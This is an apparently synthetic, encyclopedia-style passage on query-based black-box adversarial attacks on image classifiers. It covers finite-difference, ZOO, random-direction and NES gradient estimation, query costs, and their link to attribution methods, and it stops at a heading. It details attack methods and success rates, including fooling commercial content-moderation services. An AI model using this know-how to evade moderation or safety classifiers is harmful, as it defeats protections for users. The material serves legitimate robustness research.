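# Black-box adversarial attacks that estimate gradients, and the query budgets they share with black-box explanation methods

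## Attacks and explanations for a model that can only be queried

In a black-box adversarial attack, an attacker who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its outputs tries to make the model misclassify an input. Black-box explanation methods work under the same restriction, but they score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by how much each one influenced the output. Many methods of both kinds depend on the model's gradient, which they have to approximate from how outputs change when inputs change. Sending each input takes time and often costs money, so researchers in both fields count how many they send.

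### The classifier and its gradient

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which take an image and return a probability for each class. The image is represented as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, where $d$ is the input dimension. Many of the attacks were first tested on Inception v3, which takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so $d = 299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$.

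A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the model's output for an input $x$ fits a label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y(x)$ is close to 1, and grows without limit as $p_y(x)$ falls towards zero.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its $d$ sensitivities to the input values:

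$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Anyone with the model's parameters can compute all $d$ entries in one backward pass through the network (backpropagation). Attacks usually take the gradient of the loss, while explanations take the gradient of a class's probability or of its score before normalisation. The difference hardly matters for the probability. The chain rule gives $\nabla L = -\nabla p_y / p_y$, so the two gradients point in opposite directions.

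### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that differs only slightly from an ordinary input $x$ but that the model misclassifies. Researchers define "slightly" by putting a limit $\epsilon$ on a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 lets every value move by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. If all 268,203 values move that far, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is about 26, so the same numerical limit allows very different changes under the two norms.

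An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to make the model give one particular wrong label, chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and query counts for the two are not comparable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to show why such small changes can be enough. If the output is $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w^\top \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, the most effective perturbation is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output. The total change is $\epsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $d$ is the input dimension, so the effect grows with $d$ even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the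 same size does far less because its effects on the output mostly cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, the aligned perturbation has $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical effect of random signs, a factor of about 518 for Inception v3. Knowing the signs of $w$ therefore helps an attacker a great deal, and in a nonlinear network the gradient takes the place of $w$.

That substitution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step:

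$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of test images of handwritten digits. This limit is large, but tolerable because those images are nearly pure black and white. On a photograph of a panda, $\epsilon = 0.007$ was enough to change the label to "gibbon". *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works.

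Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that moves the result back to the nearest point within the limit. Under $\ell_\infty$, the projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Under $\ell_2$, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shortens the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that.

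In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Based on these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. Many black-box attacks use PGD with an estimate of the gradient instead of the true gradient.

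### Levels of access

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient exactly. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) also describes the opposite extreme, a "no-box" setting in which the attacker cannot query the model and must rely on an attack on another model transferring to it. Black-box attacks fall between these two extremes and are grouped by what the model returns when queried.

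In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class probabilities, or a loss that can be computed from them. Each query gives only one loss value, whereas a backward pass would give $d$ sensitivities, but the attacker can still estimate the gradient because small changes to the input change the loss. In a decision-based, or hard-label, attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Almost every small change to the input leaves the label unchanged, so measuring sensitivity directly gives zero nearly everywhere.

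Real services do not always fit one category. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) noted that Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only some of the top classes, and that those scores did not add up to one. Google Photos attached labels with no scores. They measured how each restriction affected targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. With all the probabilities visible, 99.2% of attacks succeeded, and the median number of queries was 11,550. With only the top class and its probability, 93.6% succeeded, at a median of 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, 90% succeeded, at a median of about 2.7 million. The label-only figures come from 100 images and the others from 1,000, but the gap in median queries is far too large for sample size to explain.

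### Counting queries

A query is one input sent to the model and one output received. The query budget is the number of queries allowed or used for one attack or explanation. Computing a gradient from the parameters does not count as a query.

Query budgets matter because providers charge for queries. Ilyas and colleagues cited an image-moderation service that cost $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after a free allowance, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. At the same rate, and ignoring the allowance, their three median query counts would cost roughly $28, $119 and $6,480 per image.

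Experimenters normally cap the number of queries per input. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual convention that an attack that has not succeeded by the cap counts as a failure. Papers then report the success rate at the cap, together with either the median number of queries or the average over successful attacks only. That average can make a better attack look worse. In a hypothetical test on 100 images with a cap of 10,000 queries, attack A fools the model on 60 images at 1,000 queries each and fails on the other 40. Attack B fools it on the same 60 images at 800 queries each, and on 30 of the other 40 at 6,000 each. B averages about 2,533 queries per success and A averages 1,000, although B succeeds on more images and needs fewer queries on the 60 where both succeed.

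| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the cap | 60% | 90% |
| Average queries over successes | 1,000 | 2,533 |
| Average on the 60 images both attacks fooled | 1,000 | 800 |
| Average over all images, failures counted as 10,000 | 4,600 | 3,280 |
| Median over all images, failures counted as 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

A does no better than B on any image, but averaging only over successes makes A look two and a half times as efficient. The hard images on which A failed count toward B's average but not A's.

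The distortion occurs in published results too. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compared an established attack with a new one that reuses information from earlier steps, on Inception v3 with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Over successful attacks, the new method averaged 1,781 queries and the old one 1,735, so the new method looks slightly worse. But it failed on only 11.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for the old one, and it averaged 1,214 queries on the images the old one fooled. If every failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become about 2,730 for the new attack and 3,570 for the old. A median over all images is less fragile, provided more than half the attacks succeed, but it doesn't show how many queries the hardest images need. Success rates can be interpreted only alongside the query cap, the norm and its limit, and whether the attack was targeted.

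### Attribution

An attribution explains one output by scoring each input feature's influence on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions relative to a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that represents the absence of features, such as a black image. One of the paper's examples is a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, where a doctor might want to know which part of the image led to the grade. $F(x)$ denotes the model's output for the class being explained.

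The plain gradient needs no baseline. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the network near the input by a linear function and read off its weights:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For each pixel, the method keeps the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels. It needs only one backward pass, but the resulting maps tend to look noisy.

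Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply over distances too small for a person to notice, and averaged it over $n$ randomly perturbed copies of the input:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + z_k), \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The average approximates a gradient smoothed with radius $\sigma$. They recommended a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, which is two to four times the attack limit of 0.05, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They judged this by eye because there is no correct map to compare with.

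Noise is not the only trouble with the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues give a model with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

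$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral to within 5%, with one gradient computation per point. The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the input always gets an attribution of zero, even if it belongs to the object that the model recognised. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only this method satisfies a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report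 that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion score in *RISE* to compare attributions without asking people which ones look right. The tester removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the model's probability for the class after each removal. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better, since the probability should fall sharply early on if the top-scored pixels mattered. On ImageNet photographs, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports scores of 0.029 for Integrated Gradients and 0.033 for SmoothGrad. Each removal step requires a query, so testing an explanation also uses queries. Sundararajan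 and colleagues noted a weakness in tests of this type, which is that the probability may fall only because an image with missing pixels resembles nothing in the training data.

Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels by setting them to a constant value rather than blurring them, because in deletion, much as in an attack, "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and a good classifier can often fill in a blurred region.

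All three attribution methods need the model's parameters, which people who want explanations often lack. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) notes that many predictive models are proprietary and that health care and criminal justice are beginning to rely on them. Someone explaining such a model, like an attacker, wants a gradient and can only use queries to get it. But the attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, while the explainer has to score every feature and can't tell from the model's output when the scores are good enough, so the two may not need the same number of queries.

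## 2017: estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

Before 2017, most black-box attackers trained a substitute model, computed adversarial examples on it by backpropagation, and hoped that the target model would misclassify them too. This carry-over from one model to another is called transferability. The attackers did not try to recover the target's gradient.

### Attacks through a substitute model

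Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could build a substitute from the target's labels alone. They worked with MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 grey images of handwritten digits, and began with either 150 of its test images or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. They queried the target for a label for each image and trained a small network on the answers. From each image $x$ they then made a new one,

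$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla F_y(x)\big),$$

where $F_y$ is the substitute's output for the label $y$ that the target had returned, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help to locate the boundaries between the target's classes. Images of random noise did not work. Each round of labelling and retraining doubles the set, and six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400.

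A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on the first substitute with $\epsilon = 0.3$, even though that substitute classified only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly. With the trackpad digits, the misclassification rate was 78.72%. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of examples after only 800 queries. Those queries are used to train the substitute, which can then attack any number of images. Papernot and colleagues attacked 10,000, so they used less than a tenth of a query per image, which no attack that estimates the target's gradient separately for each image can match.

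But these were untargeted attacks on small, simple images, with a large perturbation limit. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested the method on targeted attacks, giving the substitute the same architecture as the target. It succeeded in at most 26.74% of attempts on MNIST and 11.48% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They considered the method impractical for Inception v3, because a large enough substitute would need too much training data.

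### Finite differences

The alternative is to measure the target's gradient directly. Let $f$ be the loss that the attacker computes from the model's output, and let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of changing one input value by a small step $h$:

$$f(x + he_i) = f(x) + h\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{h^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} + \frac{h^3}{6}\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^3} + \dots$$

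Subtracting $f(x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives the forward difference. Its leading error is proportional to $h$. The central difference also uses a step in the opposite direction, which cancels the second-derivative term and leaves an error proportional to $h^2$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i) - f(x)}{h}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i) - f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

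A full gradient takes $d+1$ queries with forward differences, because all the entries share $f(x)$, and $2d$ with central ones.

Making $h$ as small as possible does not work, because computers round their outputs. If each value of $f$ may be wrong by up to $\eta$, dividing by a tiny $h$ magnifies that error. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give bounds that combine both effects. For a single entry of the gradient they amount to

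$$\text{forward: } \frac{Lh}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h}, \qquad \text{central: } \frac{Mh^2}{6} + \frac{\eta}{h},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $M$ how fast the second derivatives change. The bound on the Euclidean error of the whole gradient is $\sqrt{d}$ times larger. The two terms are equal at $h = 2\sqrt{\eta/L}$ for forward differences and $h = \sqrt[3]{6\eta/M}$ for central ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number near 1 carries a rounding error of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With $L = M = 1$, the forward step should then be about 0.0005, for an error of at most 0.0005. The central step should be about 0.007, for an error of at most 0.00002.

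An example with three features shows both kinds of error. At the point $(1, 0.5, 0.4)$, the function $f(x) = x_1^3 + 2x_2^2 - 3x_3$ has value $0.3$ and true gradient $(3, 2, -3)$. With $h = 0.1$, raising $x_1$ to 1.1 gives $f = 0.631$ and lowering it to 0.9 gives $f = 0.029$. The forward difference is $(0.631 - 0.3)/0.1 = 3.31$ and the central difference is $(0.631 - 0.029)/0.2 = 3.01$.

| Estimate | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Queries |
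|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 3 | 2 | −3 | – |
| Forward, $h = 0.1$ | 3.31 | 2.20 | −3.00 | 4 |
| Central, $h = 0.1$ | 3.01 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 6 |
| Forward, $h = 0.004$, outputs rounded to two decimals | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4 |
| Forward, $h = 0.001$, outputs rounded to two decimals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both formulas are exact for the linear feature $x_3$, and the central formula is also exact for the quadratic feature $x_2$. When outputs are rounded, a step of 0.004 gives the wrong sizes for the gradient entries but the right signs, which are all that FGSM uses. With a step of 0.001, every output rounds to 0.30, so the estimated gradient is zero.

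The same thing happens with real classifiers. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found that changing a single pixel often left the probability of the true class unchanged. With the cross-entropy loss they had to use a step of 1.0, which on MNIST is the whole range from black to white. A step of 0.01 was enough when they switched to the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two classes, which is more sensitive when the model is very confident. On one MNIST model, single-step attacks with $\epsilon = 0.3$ succeeded on 51.6% of images with the cross-entropy and 92.9% with the log-probability difference. The difference in step size may not explain the whole gap, since the two losses also have different gradients.

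For Inception v3, one forward-difference gradient takes 268,204 queries and one central-difference gradient takes 536,406. At the image-moderation price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, these would cost about $644 and $1,287. A 100-step attack with central differences would cost nearly $129,000 per image.

### ZOO

Chen and colleagues designed ZOO (short for zeroth order optimization, meaning optimization that uses only function values) to avoid computing full gradients. They started from the white-box attack that Carlini and Wagner had introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Instead of fixing a limit on the perturbation, this attack looks for the smallest one that works, by minimising

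$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c\,f(x,t), \qquad f(x,t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t}\log p_i(x) - \log p_t(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $t$ is the target class and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss $f$ reaches zero when $t$ becomes the most probable class, and from then on only the size of the perturbation matters. Carlini and Wagner used the network's scores before normalisation, which a black-box attacker cannot see. Chen and colleagues replaced them with log-probabilities. This loses nothing, because the normalising constant cancels in the difference.

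The attack then uses coordinate descent. It picks input values at random, estimates the derivative for each with a central difference ($h = 0.0001$), and updates those values immediately. Each iteration handles 128 values and uses 256 queries. The size of each update comes from Adam, an optimization method that keeps running averages of past derivatives and their squares. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which also needs the second derivative. Estimating it takes only one more query, for $f(x)$ itself, but Adam was faster and usually produced smaller perturbations.

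Coordinate descent still has to visit a very large number of pixels. For big images, Chen and colleagues therefore optimised a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to 299 by 299 before adding it to the image. This cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. A perturbation this coarse may not fool the model, so for difficult images they increased its resolution to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 as the attack progressed. At these higher resolutions they also used importance sampling, choosing pixels more often where the perturbation had already changed most. Those regions tend to lie near the main object, and pixels in the corners seldom matter.

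On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack. Its untargeted attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. Its targeted attacks succeeded in 98.9% of attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% for the white-box attack, and the perturbations were almost the same size. Chen and colleagues reported iterations and minutes rather than queries, but the query counts can be calculated from their settings. One run on a 784-pixel MNIST image could take 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries. The attack could repeat the run up to nine times to find a good value of $c$, although it stopped a run early if the loss no longer fell.

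On Inception v3, untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs within 1,500 iterations. Chen and colleagues pointed out that this involves only 192,000 derivative estimates, fewer than the image has input values. That is enough to estimate the derivative for each variable in the reduced space about 62 times. Each estimate takes two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries. The average perturbation had an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.2, about three times that of the white-box attack but far below the 26 that an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 allows. ZOO therefore used some of its queries to make the perturbation small, which matters when comparing it with later attacks that only have to keep the perturbation within a fixed limit.

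Chen and colleagues tested the targeted attack on Inception v3 with a single photograph of a bagel, which they chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it. The target class was "grand piano", to which the model gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, which would cost about $9,400 at the image-moderation price. Without importance sampling it took until iteration 17,403, and without the gradually enlarged grid it failed. Because this test used only one image, it doesn't establish how much each technique helps in general.

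### Measuring several features at once

Bhagoji and colleagues, working independently, used finite differences to estimate the gradients in FGSM and its iterative version. With full central-difference gradients and the log-probability loss, the iterative attack fooled every model they tried on all test images. It used 62,720 queries per image on MNIST (40 steps) and 61,440 on CIFAR-10 (10 steps). They then looked for ways to estimate fewer derivatives.

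Their simplest method divides the pixels into random groups and changes all the pixels in a group together. If $v$ has a 1 for each pixel in the group and zeros elsewhere, the measurement gives the directional derivative $\nabla f \cdot v$, which is the sum of the group's partial derivatives. The method divides this sum by the number of pixels in the group and uses the result as the estimate for each of them. In the three-feature example, grouping $x_1$ with $x_2$ gives both an estimate of 2.5, which has the right sign and roughly the right size. Grouping $x_1$ with $x_3$ gives both an estimate of zero, because their partial derivatives, 3 and −3, cancel.

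The other method measures derivatives along principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies most. The attacker adds up the components, each weighted by its measured derivative, to get an approximate gradient. This requires images similar to the training data, but it worked much better for single-step attacks:

| Data and limit | Estimate | Queries | Single-step success |
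|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | All 784 pixels | 1,568 | 92.9% |
| | 100 principal components | 200 | 88.1% |
| | 112 random groups of 7 | 224 | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8$ out of 255 | All 3,072 values | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| | 400 principal components | 800 | 66.9% |

The query counts include two queries for each central difference. Bhagoji and colleagues reported 112 queries for the random groups, counting each group only once.

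In iterative attacks, random groups did as well as principal components, probably because the attack draws new groups at every step, so pixels whose gradients cancel in one step usually fall into different groups in the next. At around 8,000 queries per image, both methods succeeded on close to 100% of untargeted attacks and more than 80% of targeted ones. Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, using about 200 queries per image. In the one example they printed, the service's label changed from "drug" at 0.99 confidence to "safe" at 0.96, with a perturbation limit of 32 out of 255.

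### Searching over a few pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had already used the model's scores without calculating a gradient. They first changed single pixels at random and found that on CIFAR-10 almost 80% of the pixels they tried could change the label if the new value was extreme enough. These values were often far outside the range of a valid image.

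Their second attack, a greedy local search, keeps the image valid. It starts with a random 10% of the pixels, alters each one separately and records the probability of the true class. It then permanently changes the five pixels that lowered that probability most when altered. In the next round it tests only pixels in small squares around those five, and continues for up to 150 rounds. On one ImageNet classifier, this raised the error rate from 58.27% to 93.59%, and successful attacks changed an average of 0.43% of the pixels. Assuming that the images already misclassified stayed that way, the attack fooled the model on about 85% of the images it had classified correctly.

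Bhagoji and colleagues put the local search at 75,000 queries per image, from 500 queries in each of 150 rounds. That is closer to a maximum than an average, because the search stops when the label changes. They also reported that their own attacks succeeded more often on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The local search limits how many pixels it changes rather than the size of each change, so the two kinds of attack produce different perturbations.

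Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan described their search as an implicit approximation to the gradient, and checked this against saliency maps, the plain-gradient attributions that Simonyan and colleagues had proposed. The top 10% of pixels in the saliency map contained more than 23% of the pixels that the attack changed, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The attack used only queries, yet it found some of the same pixels as an explanation method that needs the model's parameters. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also tests pixels individually, and uses a surrogate model to decide which to try first.

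### Cost proportional to dimension

The attacks of 2017 showed that an attacker who can see class probabilities does not need a substitute model. On small images, estimated gradients worked about as well as true ones, but large images still required a very large number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers took on the order of millions of queries, which is consistent with the 3.9 million for the bagel. In *Prior Convictions*, they called the number of queries in the basic finite-difference attack prohibitive because it grows in proportion to the input dimension.

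Better choices of step cannot remove that growth. The derivative for one pixel gives no information about the others unless the attacker assumes some relation between them, and Berahas and colleagues note that finite differences with fewer than $d$ directions cannot guarantee any accuracy in general. An attacker who searches over a coarse grid or principal components needs fewer queries, but is assuming that a useful perturbation exists in that smaller space. For the bagel photograph, the search on the 32 by 32 grid did not find one.

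An attack may not need an accurate gradient, though. Bhagoji and colleagues still fooled a model on 63% of images after averaging the derivatives in groups of seven. *AutoZOOM* (2018) changed all the pixels at once in random directions instead of measuring each coordinate separately, which made the estimate less accurate but took far fewer queries.

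## 2018: random directions, and how accurate an attack's gradient must be

Changing every input value at once gives a single number, the directional derivative, which mixes the effects of all the values. An attacker can separate those effects by measuring in many random directions. The random-direction estimator does this by multiplying each direction by the derivative measured along it, then averaging the results. In 2018 two research groups used it to attack image classifiers. One group's targeted attacks typically took less than a twentieth of the queries that finite differences need to estimate one gradient.

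The three-feature function used earlier has the gradient $(3, 2, -3)$. If each entry of the direction $v$ is 1 or −1, there are eight possible directions. Opposite directions give the same estimate, so four cases are enough:

| Direction $v$ | Derivative $\nabla f \cdot v$ | Estimate $(\nabla f \cdot v)\,v$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 8 | (8, 8, −8) |
| (1, −1, 1) | −2 | (−2, 2, −2) |
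| (1, −1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4) |
| Average | | (3, 2, −3) |

Three of the four estimates have a wrong sign, and all four have wrong sizes, but their average is exact. Entry $i$ of an estimate is the true value $g_i$ plus a term $g_j v_i v_j$ for every other feature $j$. The product $v_i v_j$ is 1 as often as −1, so these extra terms cancel when averaged over many directions, but not over a few. For an image with 268,203 values, each entry has 268,202 extra terms.

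### The smoothed gradient

Most attacks draw directions from a Gaussian distribution and take steps of a finite size, the smoothing radius $\sigma$. With finite steps, the estimator targets the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. Let $F_\sigma$ be the expected loss when Gaussian noise perturbs the input:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[f(x + \sigma u)\big] = \int f(y)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,dy, \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

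The integral uses the perturbed input $y = x + \sigma u$ as its variable. Written this way, $x$ appears only in the density $\pi$, so differentiating with respect to $x$ never requires a derivative of $f$. The next step rewrites the gradient of the density through its logarithm, using $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. For a Gaussian,

$$\nabla_x \log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{y - x}{\sigma^2} = \frac{u}{\sigma}.$$

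Substituting this gives the Gaussian smoothing identity:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \int f(y)\,\pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(y \mid x)\,dy = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side from queries alone, because it contains only model outputs and directions the attacker chose. If $f$ is differentiable, moving the gradient inside the expectation gives $\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \sigma u)]$, the smoothed gradient that SmoothGrad approximates by averaging true gradients. For exact outputs, Berahas and colleagues bound the distance between the smoothed gradient and the gradient at $x$ by $\sqrt{d}\,L\sigma$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes.

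### Paired sampling

Averaging $f(x+\sigma u)\,u/\sigma$ directly works badly. To first order, $f(x + \sigma u)$ is $f(x) + \sigma\,\nabla f \cdot u$, so each sample is the sum of a useful term $(\nabla f \cdot u)\,u$ and a useless term $f(x)\,u/\sigma$. With a loss of 2 and $\sigma = 0.001$, the useless term is $2{,}000\,u$. It averages to zero over many samples, but Berahas and colleagues point out that the variance it causes grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks.

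Subtracting $f(x)$ from each output removes the useless part and costs one extra query. This is the one-sided version, which takes $q + 1$ queries for $q$ directions. Paired, or antithetic, sampling removes it by querying each direction together with its opposite:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

This two-sided version takes $2q$ queries. The two formulas are again the forward and central differences, but measured along random directions instead of single pixels, so the two-sided one cancels the effect of the second derivatives.

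Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, measured how much this matters. He ran PGD with estimated gradients on 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and a cap of one million queries. The target was always the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

| Directions | $\sigma$ | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
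| Gaussian, two-sided | 0.01 | 100% | 14,815 |
| | 0.001 | 100% | 17,723 |
| | 0.0001 | 100% | 20,222 |
| Random signs, two-sided | 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 |
| | 0.001 | 100% | 17,442 |
| | 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 |
| Random signs, one-sided | 0.01 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| | 0.001 | 91.59% | 23,816 |
| | 0.0001 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

Two-sided attacks succeeded on every image at every smoothing radius. The one-sided attack nearly always failed at a radius of 0.01. Moving all 268,203 values by 0.01 changes the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 5.2, and over that distance the curvature of the loss can easily outweigh its slope. At a radius of 0.0001, the distance is about 0.05, and the one-sided attack needed about half as many queries as the two-sided attack, as expected when each direction takes one query instead of two. An attacker who can tune the radius can save queries with one-sided sampling,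 but the tuning also uses queries.

Hayes concluded that the distribution of the directions hardly matters, and directions with entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave similar results. But his printed formula divides by the entries of each direction instead of multiplying by them. The two operations give the same result only when every entry is 1 or −1, as with random signs, so his Gaussian results may not come from the estimator above.

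### Where the estimator came from

Optimization researchers used random directions long before anyone attacked a classifier with them. James Spall introduced simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) in 1992. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, one SPSA estimate takes two queries however large the input is. SPSA divides the measured derivative by each entry of the direction, which is the same as multiplying by the entry if every entry is 1 or −1. Gaussian entries would not work, because they can fall so close to zero that their reciprocals have no finite variance.

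Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny analysed a random gradient-free method (RGF) that measures the slope along one random direction per step, again with two function values. According to Berahas and colleagues, the steps must be about $d$ times smaller than with an accurate gradient, so the method needs about $d$ times as many. At least in theory, it therefore needs no fewer function values in total than finite differences.

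Natural evolution strategies (NES) keep a probability distribution over candidate solutions, rather than a single candidate, and shift it to improve the expected score. Daan Wierstra and colleagues set out this approach in 2014. If the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, only its centre can move, and the direction to move it is exactly $\nabla F_\sigma$. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used this form, with paired sampling, for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and attackers adopted it from that work.

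| Method | Usual directions | Differences | Queries for $q$ directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Random signs | Two-sided | $2q$ |
| RGF | Gaussian or of length 1 | One-sided | $q+1$ |
| NES | Gaussian | Two-sided | $2q$ |

Directions of length 1 shrink the average estimate by a factor of $d$. This doesn't affect the attacks, because they use only the signs of the estimate or divide it by its length.

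### Attacks with NES

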